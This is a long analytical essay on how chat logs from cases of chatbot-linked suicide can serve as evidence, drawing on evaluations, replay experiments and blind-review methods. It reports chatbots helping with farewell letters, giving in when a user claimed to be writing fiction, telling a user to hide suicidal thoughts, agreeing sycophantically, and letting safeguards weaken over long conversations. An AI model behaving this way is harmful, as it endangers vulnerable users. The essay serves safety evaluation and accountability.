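Even when nobody can establish why a user died, an authentic chat log proves that one version of the model produced a particular reply, given the earlier messages and whatever it had stored about the user. If a company claimed that its chatbot never helps a suicidal user write a farewell letter, a single log like Sophie Rottenberg's would refute that claim.

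Companies seldom claim that their chatbots always respond safely. On the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI said that it trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis hotlines, the Los Angeles Times reported. Raine's log would contradict a promise that ChatGPT always responds safely, but it is consistent with OpenAI's statement, because training makes a reply more likely without guaranteeing it.

It also matters which model produced the reply, because ChatGPT is a product and OpenAI has changed the model behind it many times. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and could not tell which model nine of them had used. Such a log still proves that the product gave the reply, but nobody can be sure of testing the same model again.

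### Patterns worth testing

Researchers can also use one log to decide what to look for in others. Adam Raine's most troubling exchanges came after months of conversation, and in one of them ChatGPT withheld information, then gave it to him because he said he was building a character. Sophie Rottenberg got help with her farewell letter the third time she asked. Researchers can test other conversations to find out whether these details are coincidences or weaknesses that affect many users.

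The suspicion that safeguards can weaken in long conversations has a good deal of support. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that this can happen with its own safeguards. Its admission is stronger evidence than any one family's log, because the company can examine far more conversations and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of conversation history on chatbots' replies, using excerpts from real conversations in which users had experienced delusions. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0 per cent of the new replies failed to discourage self-harm. The share rose to 41.1 per cent when the researchers put another 350 messages from the original conversation before the excerpt. A long history seems to make chatbots less protective, but that doesn't mean it makes them more likely to help with a suicide. In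 a separate analysis, 100 extra messages lowered the share of replies that discouraged harm by about 4 percentage points but had no detectable effect on the share that facilitated it.

Even "less protective" may be too simple a description of the model's behaviour. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 mental health practitioners and trainees play fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors, one per message. They assessed 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, the model that seemed to disengage as users disclosed more. By the seventh message, it was 16 per cent as likely to invite the client to keep talking as at the start, but the odds that it acknowledged the risk rose by 62 per cent about every two messages. Because each message also added a risk factor, the study can't show how much of the change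 came from the conversation getting longer and how much from it becoming more alarming.

Later evidence also supports the suspicion about fiction. Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, reported in August 2026 that recent models will still do creative writing even when the details suggest that it may be about the user's own suicide. In the few cases where those models still helped someone prepare for death, they also tended to treat the request as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note. The weakness visible in the two published logs was therefore still present in models newer than the ones those two people had used.

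### Failures without a denominator

Calculating a failure rate from the failures in a log requires deciding which other conversations are comparable. In an invented example, a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users gives 900 of them a bad reply about suicide in one week. The failure rate is less than one in a million among all users, and 0.05 per cent among the 1.8 million who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If all 900 belonged to a group of 9,000 suicidal users who said they were writing fiction, the failure rate in that group would be 10 per cent.

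All of these figures are accurate, though a company would rather quote the one in a million and a plaintiff would rather quote the 10 per cent. An engineer deciding whether to change how the chatbot handles fiction needs the 10 per cent, because it measures how often the chatbot goes wrong in that situation. A regulator who wants to know how many people the fault affects needs the 900.

Counting published cases cannot show which of two chatbots is worse. If one has ten times as many suicidal users as its rival and fails half as often, it will still give five times as many bad replies. Only some deaths become known cases, which can distort the count further. A fair comparison requires sending both chatbots the same messages and judging the replies by the same standard.

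### Motive and disposition

The Raine family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach", which implies that it had a goal for the user. The worst replies in the complaint may give readers the same impression, but more than one process could have produced those replies, and the log doesn't show which one did.

ChatGPT told Adam it was wise not to open up to his mother for now. Adam was already reluctant to tell his family, so the reply might reflect either a general tendency to keep users away from other people or a tendency to agree with whatever a user seems inclined to do. Rereading his log can't show which, because either tendency could have produced the reply. Researchers could test this with thousands of invented students who are worried about an exam and want to talk to their parents. A chatbot that isolates people would discourage them, while one that agrees with people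 would encourage them.

Real chat logs offer some evidence that chatbots tend to agree with users. In the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages of a user doing so. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Affectionate replies may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both write romantic messages and stay longer.

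Some models generate intermediate text, often called reasoning, before they reply. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues read examples of this text from a large Qwen model that had given harmful replies. The text often described the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role play, and the reply as therefore permitted. This suggests that the replies came from misjudging the situation rather than from an aim to do harm, though such text can leave out what actually influenced a reply.

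Whether people at OpenAI put users' time online ahead of their safety is a different question because it concerns human motives. A chat log provides little evidence about those motives, much less than documents and testimony do.

### Design, internal documents and later fixes

A harmful reply could result from how a company trained the model, the memory feature, the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions to the model) or a filter that failed to catch it. The words in the log might be identical in each case. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to increase the time people spent with it. They also say that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the release of GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". OpenAI says its goal is to be helpful and not to hold people's attention.

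Internal documents could provide evidence for or against both accounts. Test results from before the release would show which failures OpenAI knew about and how common they were. Minutes or emails might show that staff had proposed a safer version, and why managers accepted or rejected it. Evidence that teams had targets for time spent in the app would support the family's account, while evidence that they measured success by whether users got what they came for would support the company's.

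According to the Los Angeles Times, Reuters reported in 2025 that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta said that those conversations should not be allowed and that it was revising the document. A parent who found a romantic exchange in a child's log could not have known whether the chatbot had broken its rules or followed them. The document shows that the rules allowed such exchanges, although it doesn't show how many children had them.

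Documents need the same care as logs, because a lawyer who knows how the case ended can usually find an internal warning that looks prophetic. A warning is stronger evidence if the person who wrote it gave reasons, if it reached someone who could act, and if staff weren't sending similar warnings about all the other features.

A change that a company makes after a death does not by itself show that its product was inadequate before. The company may have learned something from the death that it could not reasonably have known earlier, and careful companies also improve products that were already adequate. In August 2025, OpenAI said it planned to introduce parental controls and was exploring a way for teenagers to add an emergency contact. That statement need not be an admission that ChatGPT should have had these features all along. If every fix counted as an admission, a company facing a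 lawsuit would have a reason to leave the fault in place.

Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars the use of later precautions to prove negligence. However, in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the section does not apply to strict liability claims over defective products, where the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. Jurors in a case like the Raines' might therefore be able to consider later changes for a strict liability claim but have to disregard them for a negligence claim. Federal Rule 407 bars such evidence for both kinds of claim, but it lets a plaintiff use a later fix to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that.

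A fix can fairly prove only that a company was able to make the change by the date it did. To show negligence, a family would also need evidence that the company could have made the change earlier and had good enough reason to. A plan for the same feature, written a year before the death and shelved, would be strong evidence of both.

### Replaying a conversation

The most direct way to estimate a failure rate from a single log is to replay it. An engineer loads the model version the user had, with the same system prompt, stored memories and settings. She feeds in the log up to a chosen message from the user, saves the model's reply and starts again from the same point. After a thousand runs, reviewers count the replies that break a standard they fixed beforehand. If 40 do, the failure rate at that point in that conversation is about 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly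 3 to 5 per cent.

The engineer can then change one thing at a time to look for a cause. If the failure rate drops from 4 per cent to 0.5 per cent when she removes the stored memories, memory contributed to the failures. If it drops almost to zero when she feeds in only the user's last message, the failures depended on the earlier conversation. Such an experiment can link a reply to a design choice more firmly than an internal email can, because it tests the choice directly.

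The result depends heavily on where the replay starts. By the final night of a long conversation, a chatbot may already have agreed with the user many times, and perhaps 40 per cent of its replies would be bad if the replay started there. That rate can't be applied to suicidal users in general, because few conversations may reach such a point. An engineer who replays only the worst moment has also chosen that moment with hindsight. Replaying from every message in which the user mentioned suicide would give a fairer picture.

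A published case will usually look better in a replay than it did originally, even if the model has not changed. Suppose that 1,000 people send a chatbot similar messages and 10 per cent get a bad reply. If someone replays each of those 100 conversations once, only about ten will go wrong again. The failure rate appears to have fallen from 100 to 10 per cent, but only because the replay was limited to conversations that had gone badly the first time. A company could truthfully announce that its model now responds acceptably in 90 per cent of the conversations that had hurt people, without having improved the model.

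In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 people and had each model reply to every user message in turn. Of the original replies they checked for facilitating self-harm or violence, 11.7 per cent did so, compared with 6.7 per cent when GPT-4o replied to the same excerpts. The researchers expected a drop because they had deliberately selected harmful conversations. Only about 64 per cent of the original replies definitely came from GPT-4o, which could also explain some of the difference. The researchers add that they could not reproduce the original system prompts or memories, so the replay may underestimate how often chatbots fail in actual use.

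They also ran each model only once per message. That is enough to estimate an average over thousands of messages, but not the probability of any particular reply. For a court case about one reply, an engineer would have to send the model the same message many times.

Outsiders usually can't reproduce the conditions of the original conversation. Transluce could test GPT-4o and other older models only through the developer API, because their makers had withdrawn them from the consumer apps. The companies may still have the old models, system prompts and memory records, and a court could order them to run a supervised replay. Even then, a log can lack a photograph or document that the user uploaded. To protect privacy, Moore and colleagues also replaced names with invented ones, sometimes with professional titles attached. They suspect that these looked out of place and may have hinted to the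 models that they were being tested.

Even if every file had survived, there would be a more basic obstacle, because the user's next message in the log no longer fits once the model gives a different reply. When ChatGPT resisted Adam's follow-up question in March 2025, he said he was building a character. If a replayed model instead offered to call someone with him, nobody knows how he would have replied. *DelusionEval* avoids this problem by returning to the original log after each reply, so it tests single replies rather than whole conversations. To test whole conversations, researchers have to invent the user's replies too.

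### Tests that count successes and failures

Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Software scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Because each invented user can talk to every model, the results allow a fair comparison between models, which published cases do not.

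Transluce found almost no instances of recent models endorsing or facilitating suicide. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A chat log from early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to these behaviours in today's chatbots.

A failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. According to Axios' *Study*, a news report on the evaluation, Transluce found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. For example, a model may urge a user to seek support and still write the farewell note, and a test that checked only for a hotline number would pass that reply.

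OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots, which made the invented users more realistic. Such cooperation could also give companies influence over a test of their own products. Transluce published a template of its agreements with the developers, so outsiders can at least examine the terms.

Most evaluations check whether a chatbot refers a suicidal user to help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) examined how chatbots respond when the user refuses. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, 150 with each. The scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times. The script moved on as soon as a reply contained no recommendation.

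Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7 per cent it came in the first reply. A test that ended after the first reply would have found hardly any difference between the chatbots. The average number of refusals through which a chatbot kept recommending help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The models differed in which safety behaviours they kept up, so these results don't rank them from worst to best. The four Claude models rarely kept recommending outside help, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always repeated its recommendation, but once the user had changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7 per cent of its replies. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. They found that only 2.0 per cent of the 8,818 replies that urged the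 user to get help asked what was stopping them.

Newer versions persisted less than their predecessors in raising outside help in all five pairs that Nepal and colleagues compared. This does not contradict Transluce's finding that recent models are safer, because the two tests measured different behaviour. A model can become less likely to praise suicide and also quicker to drop the subject of outside help. Results on a single measure can also worsen before they improve. In *DelusionEval*, the share of replies in the delusional category rose from 32.3 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50 per cent for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6 per cent for GPT-5.4. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes an audit of nine models in which newer versions generally scored better than older ones, except in the Grok family.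 An old log is weak evidence about a current model, but its date alone doesn't show whether the current model is better.

Simulated users allow fair comparisons because they are all alike, but this is also their main weakness. The scripted user in the refusal study had no age, history or circumstances and declined help in the same words every time. Real people hesitate, explain themselves, change their minds and drop hints. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that Mpathic tested six leading models and found that they mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but had more trouble when the signs of risk were subtle or emerged over a long conversation. A high score on explicit messages would be weak evidence of how a chatbot would answer the man who wrote that he was "done with all this".

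### Failure rates from real logs

Real logs include the hints, long histories and memories. Moore and colleagues studied 19 logs containing 391,562 messages. Software flagged 81 messages as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and two researchers confirmed 69 of them. Within the next three messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent.

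That is about seven cases. A rough calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 20 per cent, which is too narrow because the 69 messages came from at most 19 people and bad replies tend to cluster within a conversation. Software judged the replies, and it agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

The larger problem is how the 19 people were selected. Some had volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project or through journalists who had investigated their stories, and one had died by suicide. The researchers then excluded logs with no sign of delusions. Suicidal users whose chatbots had responded well had almost no chance of being included. The 9.9 per cent therefore describes a group of people who had been through something terrible, and it would be wrong to multiply it by the number of suicidal people who use ChatGPT.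 Moore and colleagues say that the sample is not representative.

Transluce found almost no such replies from recent models, but it would be equally wrong to dismiss the figure for that reason. Most of the conversations in the 19 logs were with GPT-4o, and some were far longer than any simulated one. A model could respond well in nearly every simulated conversation and still fail one real user in ten after months of shared delusions.

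A random sample of real conversations about suicide, drawn like the one in the copyright cases, would combine the strengths of simulated tests and selected logs. Until someone obtains one, the tests are better for comparing models, and the logs are better for finding failures that the tests miss.

### When a test finds no failures

A company may answer a published case by pointing out that its own tests found no such reply. How much this proves depends on the number of tests. By the formula used earlier for long logs, a model with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately

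*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass all 3,000 about one time in 20. The table applies the rule to tests of different sizes. Its last column assumes that 1.8 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and that each has one conversation in which the failure could occur.

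| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Possible bad conversations a week |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 36,000 |
| 650 | 0.46% | 8,300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,800 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 180 |

The refusal study ran 150 conversations with each chatbot, and Transluce ran an average of about 650 with each model variant. Only some of Transluce's conversations concerned suicide, so a variant that showed no suicide-related failures in testing could still have a true rate of such failures above 0.46 per cent.

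The numbers in the table are upper limits, so the true rate may be far lower. But these limits can also be too low. Nepal and colleagues used 15 opening messages ten times each, which is less informative than using 150 different messages once each. The software that scores the replies can also make mistakes. If it misses half of all failures, finding none in 3,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of 0.2 per cent.

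The rule also applies only to the kind of conversation tested. Three thousand short conversations without a failure set no upper limit on the failure rate after six months of conversation. A company that found no failures in its test and a family that has a log of one may therefore both be telling the truth. In that case, the log is especially useful to the company's engineers because it can show them which conversations they forgot to test.

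### What each claim needs

The table lists common claims about a chatbot's behaviour, what an authentic published case can show about each, and what further evidence is needed.

| Claim | What a case contributes | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot can give such a reply | Proof | Nothing, though knowing the version and full history allows others to test it |
| Its safeguards weaken in long conversations | A pattern to test | The same messages after short and long histories |
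| It often gives such replies | At least one failure | Repeated tests or a random sample of comparable conversations |
| It is worse than a rival | Nothing about the rival | The same test and standard for both |
| It tends to isolate users | Replies that fit the claim | Tests with users who want to confide in someone |
| A design choice produced the reply | A reason to examine that choice | A replay with the feature changed, supported by internal documents |
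| The company was negligent | An example of the harm at issue | What the company knew beforehand and which precautions it could have taken |
| The current version does the same | A conversation to try on it | Tests of the current version in the product people use |

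## Ways to review transcripts with less bias

To calculate a failure rate, someone has to decide which replies were bad. In a published case, that person nearly always knows that the user died. A blind review, in which reviewers know neither the ending nor which side hired them, would avoid much of the resulting bias. Researchers have tested most parts of such a review separately, but nobody seems to have published a complete blind review of a chat log after a death.

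### The steps of a blind review

A coordinator who takes no part in the judging prepares the material and runs the review in eight steps:

1. Fix the standard. Write down what a reply had to do on the date the chatbot gave it, as questions with yes-or-no answers.
2. Choose the decision points by a rule. A decision point is a message from the user that calls for a reply worth judging, such as any mention of death, self-harm or hopelessness.
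3. Cut the log at each decision point. Reviewers read up to the user's message, judge the reply, and only then see what came next.
4. Hide the ending, and hide who asked for the review.
5. Mix in logs from users who wrote similar things and lived.
6. Have several reviewers work separately.
7. Record every verdict, including those of the minority.
8. Reveal the endings last, and note each verdict that a reviewer then wants to change.

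The standard a reviewer applies needs a date because expectations of chatbots change quickly. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, warns that guidance on best practice may change "even dramatically". A reviewer who applies the rules of December 2026 to a reply from March 2025 is using hindsight about the rules, even without knowing what happened to the user.

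If professionals disagreed at the time about the right standard, the coordinator can write down two, such as the company's published rules and the strictest professional guidance then available. Reviewers answer the questions under each standard. A company with lax rules might meet them but fail the professional guidance, and readers could see which standard each verdict depends on.

Narrow questions also make verdicts more consistent. Belli and colleagues first gave a language model their whole scoring guide at once, and later split it into as many as 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with the most serious faults. Both clinicians and language models gave more consistent ratings with the questions, and their answers showed which fault had led to a low rating.

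Reviewers should explain favourable verdicts as carefully as unfavourable ones. When van Sassen and colleagues asked supervisors to assess trainee doctors, 88 per cent of the negative comments were specific, compared with 44 per cent of the positive ones. If a reviewer writes only "handled well", others can't check whether the reviewer noticed the message that mattered.

Reviewers can't reread 5,000 messages before each verdict, so the coordinator can give them the last 50 messages, every earlier message about suicide, and whatever the chatbot had stored about the user. Each side may propose more decision points, as long as reviewers can't tell who proposed them.

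### A worked example

Suppose the man who told a chatbot he was "done with all this" later wrote that he was suicidal and had not told his brother. The chatbot answered that it was wise to keep this to himself. He died a week later, and his family and the company disagree about three of the chatbot's replies.

The coordinator puts the deceased user's log in a set of 20. Five come from users who died and 15 from users who lived, matched on how often and how explicitly they had written about suicide. Each log has 10 decision points, so there are 200 replies to judge. Six clinicians each judge all 200, giving 1,200 verdicts. At five minutes a reply, each clinician needs about 17 hours.

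The table shows how many of the six clinicians found that each disputed reply broke the standard. All the figures are invented.

| Reply to the man | Before learning the ending | After learning that he died | How to report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted a letter to cancel his gym membership | 0 | 2 | Acceptable |
| Gave advice about sleep without asking what "done with all this" meant | 3 | 5 | Contested |
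| Called it wise to keep his suicidal thoughts from his brother | 6 | 6 | Broke the standard |

Only the verdicts given before the reveal count. The later ones measure how much learning the outcome influenced this panel. Suppose that, across all 20 logs, clinicians at first find fault in 96 of 300 verdicts on replies to users who died (32 per cent) and in 180 of 900 verdicts on replies to users who lived (20 per cent). After the reveal, the shares are 41 and 18 per cent. The gap has grown from 12 to 23 points, so nearly half of the final gap appeared only when the clinicians learned who had died.

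If the blinding worked, knowing the endings can't explain the remaining 12 points. But they don't show that bad replies caused deaths, because five users are far too few and people in deeper trouble may get worse replies.

People who have committed to a verdict may be reluctant to change it, so the change in verdicts after the reveal probably understates the effect of knowing the ending. A stronger test would give the same 20 logs to a second panel that knows the endings from the start. If the coordinator randomly assigned clinicians to the two panels, this would also be the missing experiment on whether knowing that a user died changes how people judge a chatbot's replies.

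### Warnings and other instructions

Warning reviewers about hindsight bias would take much less effort, but warnings have not worked well in past studies. Fischhoff found in 1977 that neither describing the bias to people nor urging them to work harder removed it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites later research in which people could not set aside what they knew even when researchers instructed or paid them to.

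In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested a warning about hindsight in a legal setting. Of people asked beforehand whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, 24 per cent said yes. Of those who judged the city after a flood, 57 per cent thought it negligent to have gone without the precaution. A third group also judged the city after the flood, but first received a judge's instruction to beware of hindsight and think of other ways events could have turned out. In that group, 56 per cent thought the city negligent.

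Asking people for specific reasons has worked better. In a 1988 experiment, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history and told some of them which of three diagnoses was correct. Fewer showed hindsight bias if they first had to write down one reason each diagnosis might have been right. Psychologists call this exercise "considering the opposite". A reader of a chat log could write down one reason someone who was not in danger might have sent the same messages.

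The exercise can backfire if people have to list too many alternatives. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than people who had to list two. Those listing ten apparently took the difficulty of finding them as a sign that the event had been inevitable. One or two alternatives are therefore enough. The exercise is most useful to relatives, journalists and jurors, who already know about the death and so cannot take part in a blind review.

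### Why hiding the ending is not enough

In van Sassen and colleagues' experiment, the patient's outcome appeared only in the last sentence of each case, so deleting that sentence would have hidden it. The outcome is usually harder to hide in a chat log, because reviewers may be able to infer it when the log ends after a user's farewell.

The coordinator can end every log at the last reply to be judged and remove the dates. Some of the matched logs should also contain farewells, since some people who write them survive, like the software engineer who showed hers to ChatGPT. Many clinicians would still recognise famous cases such as Adam Raine's, whose log newspapers have quoted widely, so the coordinator should ask reviewers whether they recognise a case and set aside the verdicts of those who do.

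A summary can reveal the outcome without stating it. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) asked four language models to diagnose 1,053 emergency patients by choosing from a list of 50 diagnostic groups. The models were right in 25.4 per cent of cases when they read a reconstruction of what staff knew when the patient arrived, 39.7 per cent when they read summaries written from the later records, and 45.3 per cent when they read the histories from the patients' discharge papers. The gaps remained about as large after the names of diagnoses were deleted from all the texts.

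Someone who knows the diagnosis may select the symptoms that point to it, even without naming it. Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on this effect, because the reconstruction lacked the history that doctors took at the bedside. A chat log has an advantage because its messages were written as events happened. Reviewers should read those messages rather than a lawyer's or clinician's account of them.

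Reviewers who don't know how a case ended may still assume an ending. In *Perception of Suicide Risk in Mental Health Professionals*, Gale, Hawley and colleagues (2016) gave 400 British doctors, nurses and social workers a short account of a fictional young man with a long-term mental illness. Participants read that his case was one of 20, of which 10 had ended in suicide, and had to decide whether his had. Overall, 58 per cent decided that it had, as did 65 per cent of the doctors, and 46 per cent of participants put their chance of being right at about 80 per cent or higher.

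Gale and colleagues interpret the result as a bias towards suicide. The result is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because everyone read the same account. If the man resembled the suicide cases even slightly more than the others, answering "suicide" was reasonable, and all 400 participants could have given that answer without bias. But the researchers had deliberately given him features that do not strongly predict suicidal thinking, so the participants' confidence is hard to justify.

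Clinicians who join a study of chatbots and suicide will probably also assume that most of the users died. The coordinator should therefore tell them how many users lived and ask them to guess from each log whether the user died. If they guess that most of the 15 survivors died, they may have judged the replies almost as harshly as if they had known of a death, in which case hiding the outcomes did little to reduce hindsight bias.

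### How far clinicians agree

The best evidence about agreement on whole conversations comes from a test of VERA-MH. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and invented users with different levels of suicide risk. Three of six clinicians rated each conversation on five points:

- whether the chatbot detected the risk
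- whether it asked about the risk
- whether it guided the user to human help
- whether it was supportive
- whether it kept within the limits of an AI

The clinicians rated each reply "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 74.7 per cent of cases. The most common disagreement, accounting for 63 of the 229 disagreements, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The scoring rules may be partly responsible, because a single serious fault is enough for the worst rating, so noticing one missing question can change a clinician's rating from best to worst.

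Clinicians agreed far less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three psychiatrists rated 360 single replies on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential for harm. Differences between the replies accounted for only about 27 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from error. Replies about suicide were among the most disputed.

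Much of the disagreement was consistent and principled. One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the replies a 2 out of 5 for keeping within proper boundaries, wanting the chatbot to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which doesn't represent either psychiatrist's judgment.

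Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Bentley and colleagues asked mainly whether the chatbot had done specific things, while Jafari and colleagues asked for ratings of broader qualities. Bentley's clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, and received feedback after each set of 30 conversations. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different approaches. Agreement among clinicians from one company may therefore overstate how much a family's experts would agree with OpenAI's.

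Clinicians may agree more easily about how much danger a user was in than about the chatbot's reply. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists separately rated the suicide risk in 20 online posts on a four-step scale and never differed by more than one step. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to have reviewers judge separately, at each decision point, how much danger the messages indicated and whether the reply was good enough for that level of danger. If reviewers agree on the danger but not on the reply, they disagree about how good a reply must be, not about what the user meant.

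### What to do with a split verdict

Suppose that 30 per cent of qualified clinicians would condemn a reply. A single reviewer chosen at random would condemn it 30 per cent of the time, a majority of a three-person panel about 22 per cent of the time, and a majority of a seven-person panel about 13 per cent of the time. Larger panels are less likely to present a minority view as the majority's, but a simple majority verdict leaves out the most informative result, which is the proportion of clinicians who would condemn the reply.

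In a lawsuit over the same reply, if the family's lawyers consult five clinicians, they have an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one who condemns it (1 − 0.7⁵). The company's lawyers are almost certain to find one who approves. Jurors would then hear one expert on each side and might conclude that the profession is evenly divided.

When blind reviewers disagree about a reply, their reviews give little support to either the claim that any competent listener would have answered differently or a company's claim that the reply was safe. If a third of clinicians consider a reply dangerous, the developer has good reason to change it, especially if the alternative is a brief question about what the user meant.

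### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review thousands of logs without more strangers reading them. Engineers can also blind a model to the user's death in a way they can't blind people, because they can always start a fresh copy and leave the death out of its input.

Leaving information out works much better than telling a model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor asked two models, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model, for decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared these answers with the "blind" answers the same models gave without information about race or gender. Instructions to ignore race and gender reduced some of the bias between groups, but moved individual answers further from the blind ones. Telling GPT-4.1 to answer as if it did not know the person's race and gender more than doubled its average distance from its blind answers. Letting the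 models consult a copy of themselves that had never received the information brought their answers much closer to the blind ones.

An engineer should also hide earlier ratings. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, showed eight models 20 texts, sometimes with a low score that a previous judge had supposedly given. The scores were random, but seven of the models rated the texts lower when a score was included. The share of texts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted fell by 22 percentage points. Neither a warning to disregard the score nor an instruction to reason step by step reduced the overall effect.

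Recorded outcomes of similar cases can influence a model even more. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, asked models to decide borderline requests, such as refunds, after reading three closely similar past cases. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals of the same requests by about 30 to 55 percentage points. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were recorded, strong past cases lowered one model's approval rate by 26 points compared with weak ones, perhaps because the request looked worse beside them.

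A model that reads a contested log after three similar logs marked "user died" might rate it more harshly. It might also rate a mediocre reply higher after three terrible ones. Nobody has tested either effect on chat logs, but an engineer can avoid both by giving each log to a fresh copy of the model.

A model reviewing a transcript may already know about the case from its training data. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026), a study of how models rate news about health care companies, addresses this problem by comparing current models with one trained only on text from before 2020. It lists Claude Sonnet 4's training data as ending on 31 March 2025, eleven days before Adam Raine died, so that model could not have learned of his death in training. GPT-5.4-mini's data run to 31 August 2025, after his parents sued. But an older model may also be a worse reviewer, so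 a difference between the two models' judgments would not necessarily be due to hindsight.

No published study seems to have tested whether telling a language model that a user died changes its rating of a chatbot's reply. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) includes an experiment on hindsight, but it used everyday events. The closest work may be a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues, cited by Jhang, which found that models judged the course of a patient's illness differently when given the outcome. Jhang also shows why one model can't replace a panel by giving several answers at once. Asking models to weight five estimates raised their errors by about 2 to 4 percentage points.

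Models' ratings agree fairly well with clinicians' when both use the same detailed questions. In the VERA-MH test, GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' majority ratings was 0.81. But of the 106 ratings in which most clinicians saw a high potential for harm, each of the four models tested as reviewers missed between 16 and 24, so a company that relied on one to find its worst replies would miss roughly a fifth of them.

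High raw agreement between reviewers can also be misleading. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model and two experts judged whether a simulated counsellor's behaviour was harmful in 100 conversations. They agreed in 78 to 87 per cent of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The conversations came from a test of harmful behaviour, so a reviewer who called every one harmful would probably have agreed with the experts most of the time.

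Language models are more reliable for comparing chatbots than for judging a single reply. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports that model judges tended to rank chatbots similarly but often scored them differently, and that their safety ratings were among the less reliable. A dispute over one death depends on whether a particular reply was acceptable, so a model's rating should only help people decide which replies to examine.

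### The context that blinding removes

A family could object that a blind review hides the most important fact in the case, the user's death. The death shows how vulnerable the user was, and a clinician who doesn't know about it may mistake a real warning for a passing mood.

A fair review hides only what happened after the reply, including the death, because the chatbot didn't have that information when it replied. Reviewers see everything the chatbot did have, including the user's stated age, uploaded photographs and stored memories. If those facts showed how vulnerable the user was, reviewers will see that. The death can still count as evidence later, when a court considers what caused it or which internal documents to demand.

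The company may have had information that the chatbot didn't. If its software flagged hundreds of messages but never passed those flags to the model, a reviewer who reads only the conversation won't see them. The panel can judge the chatbot's replies first, then receive the dated flags and judge what the company should have done. Reviewers don't need to know that the user died to make either judgment.

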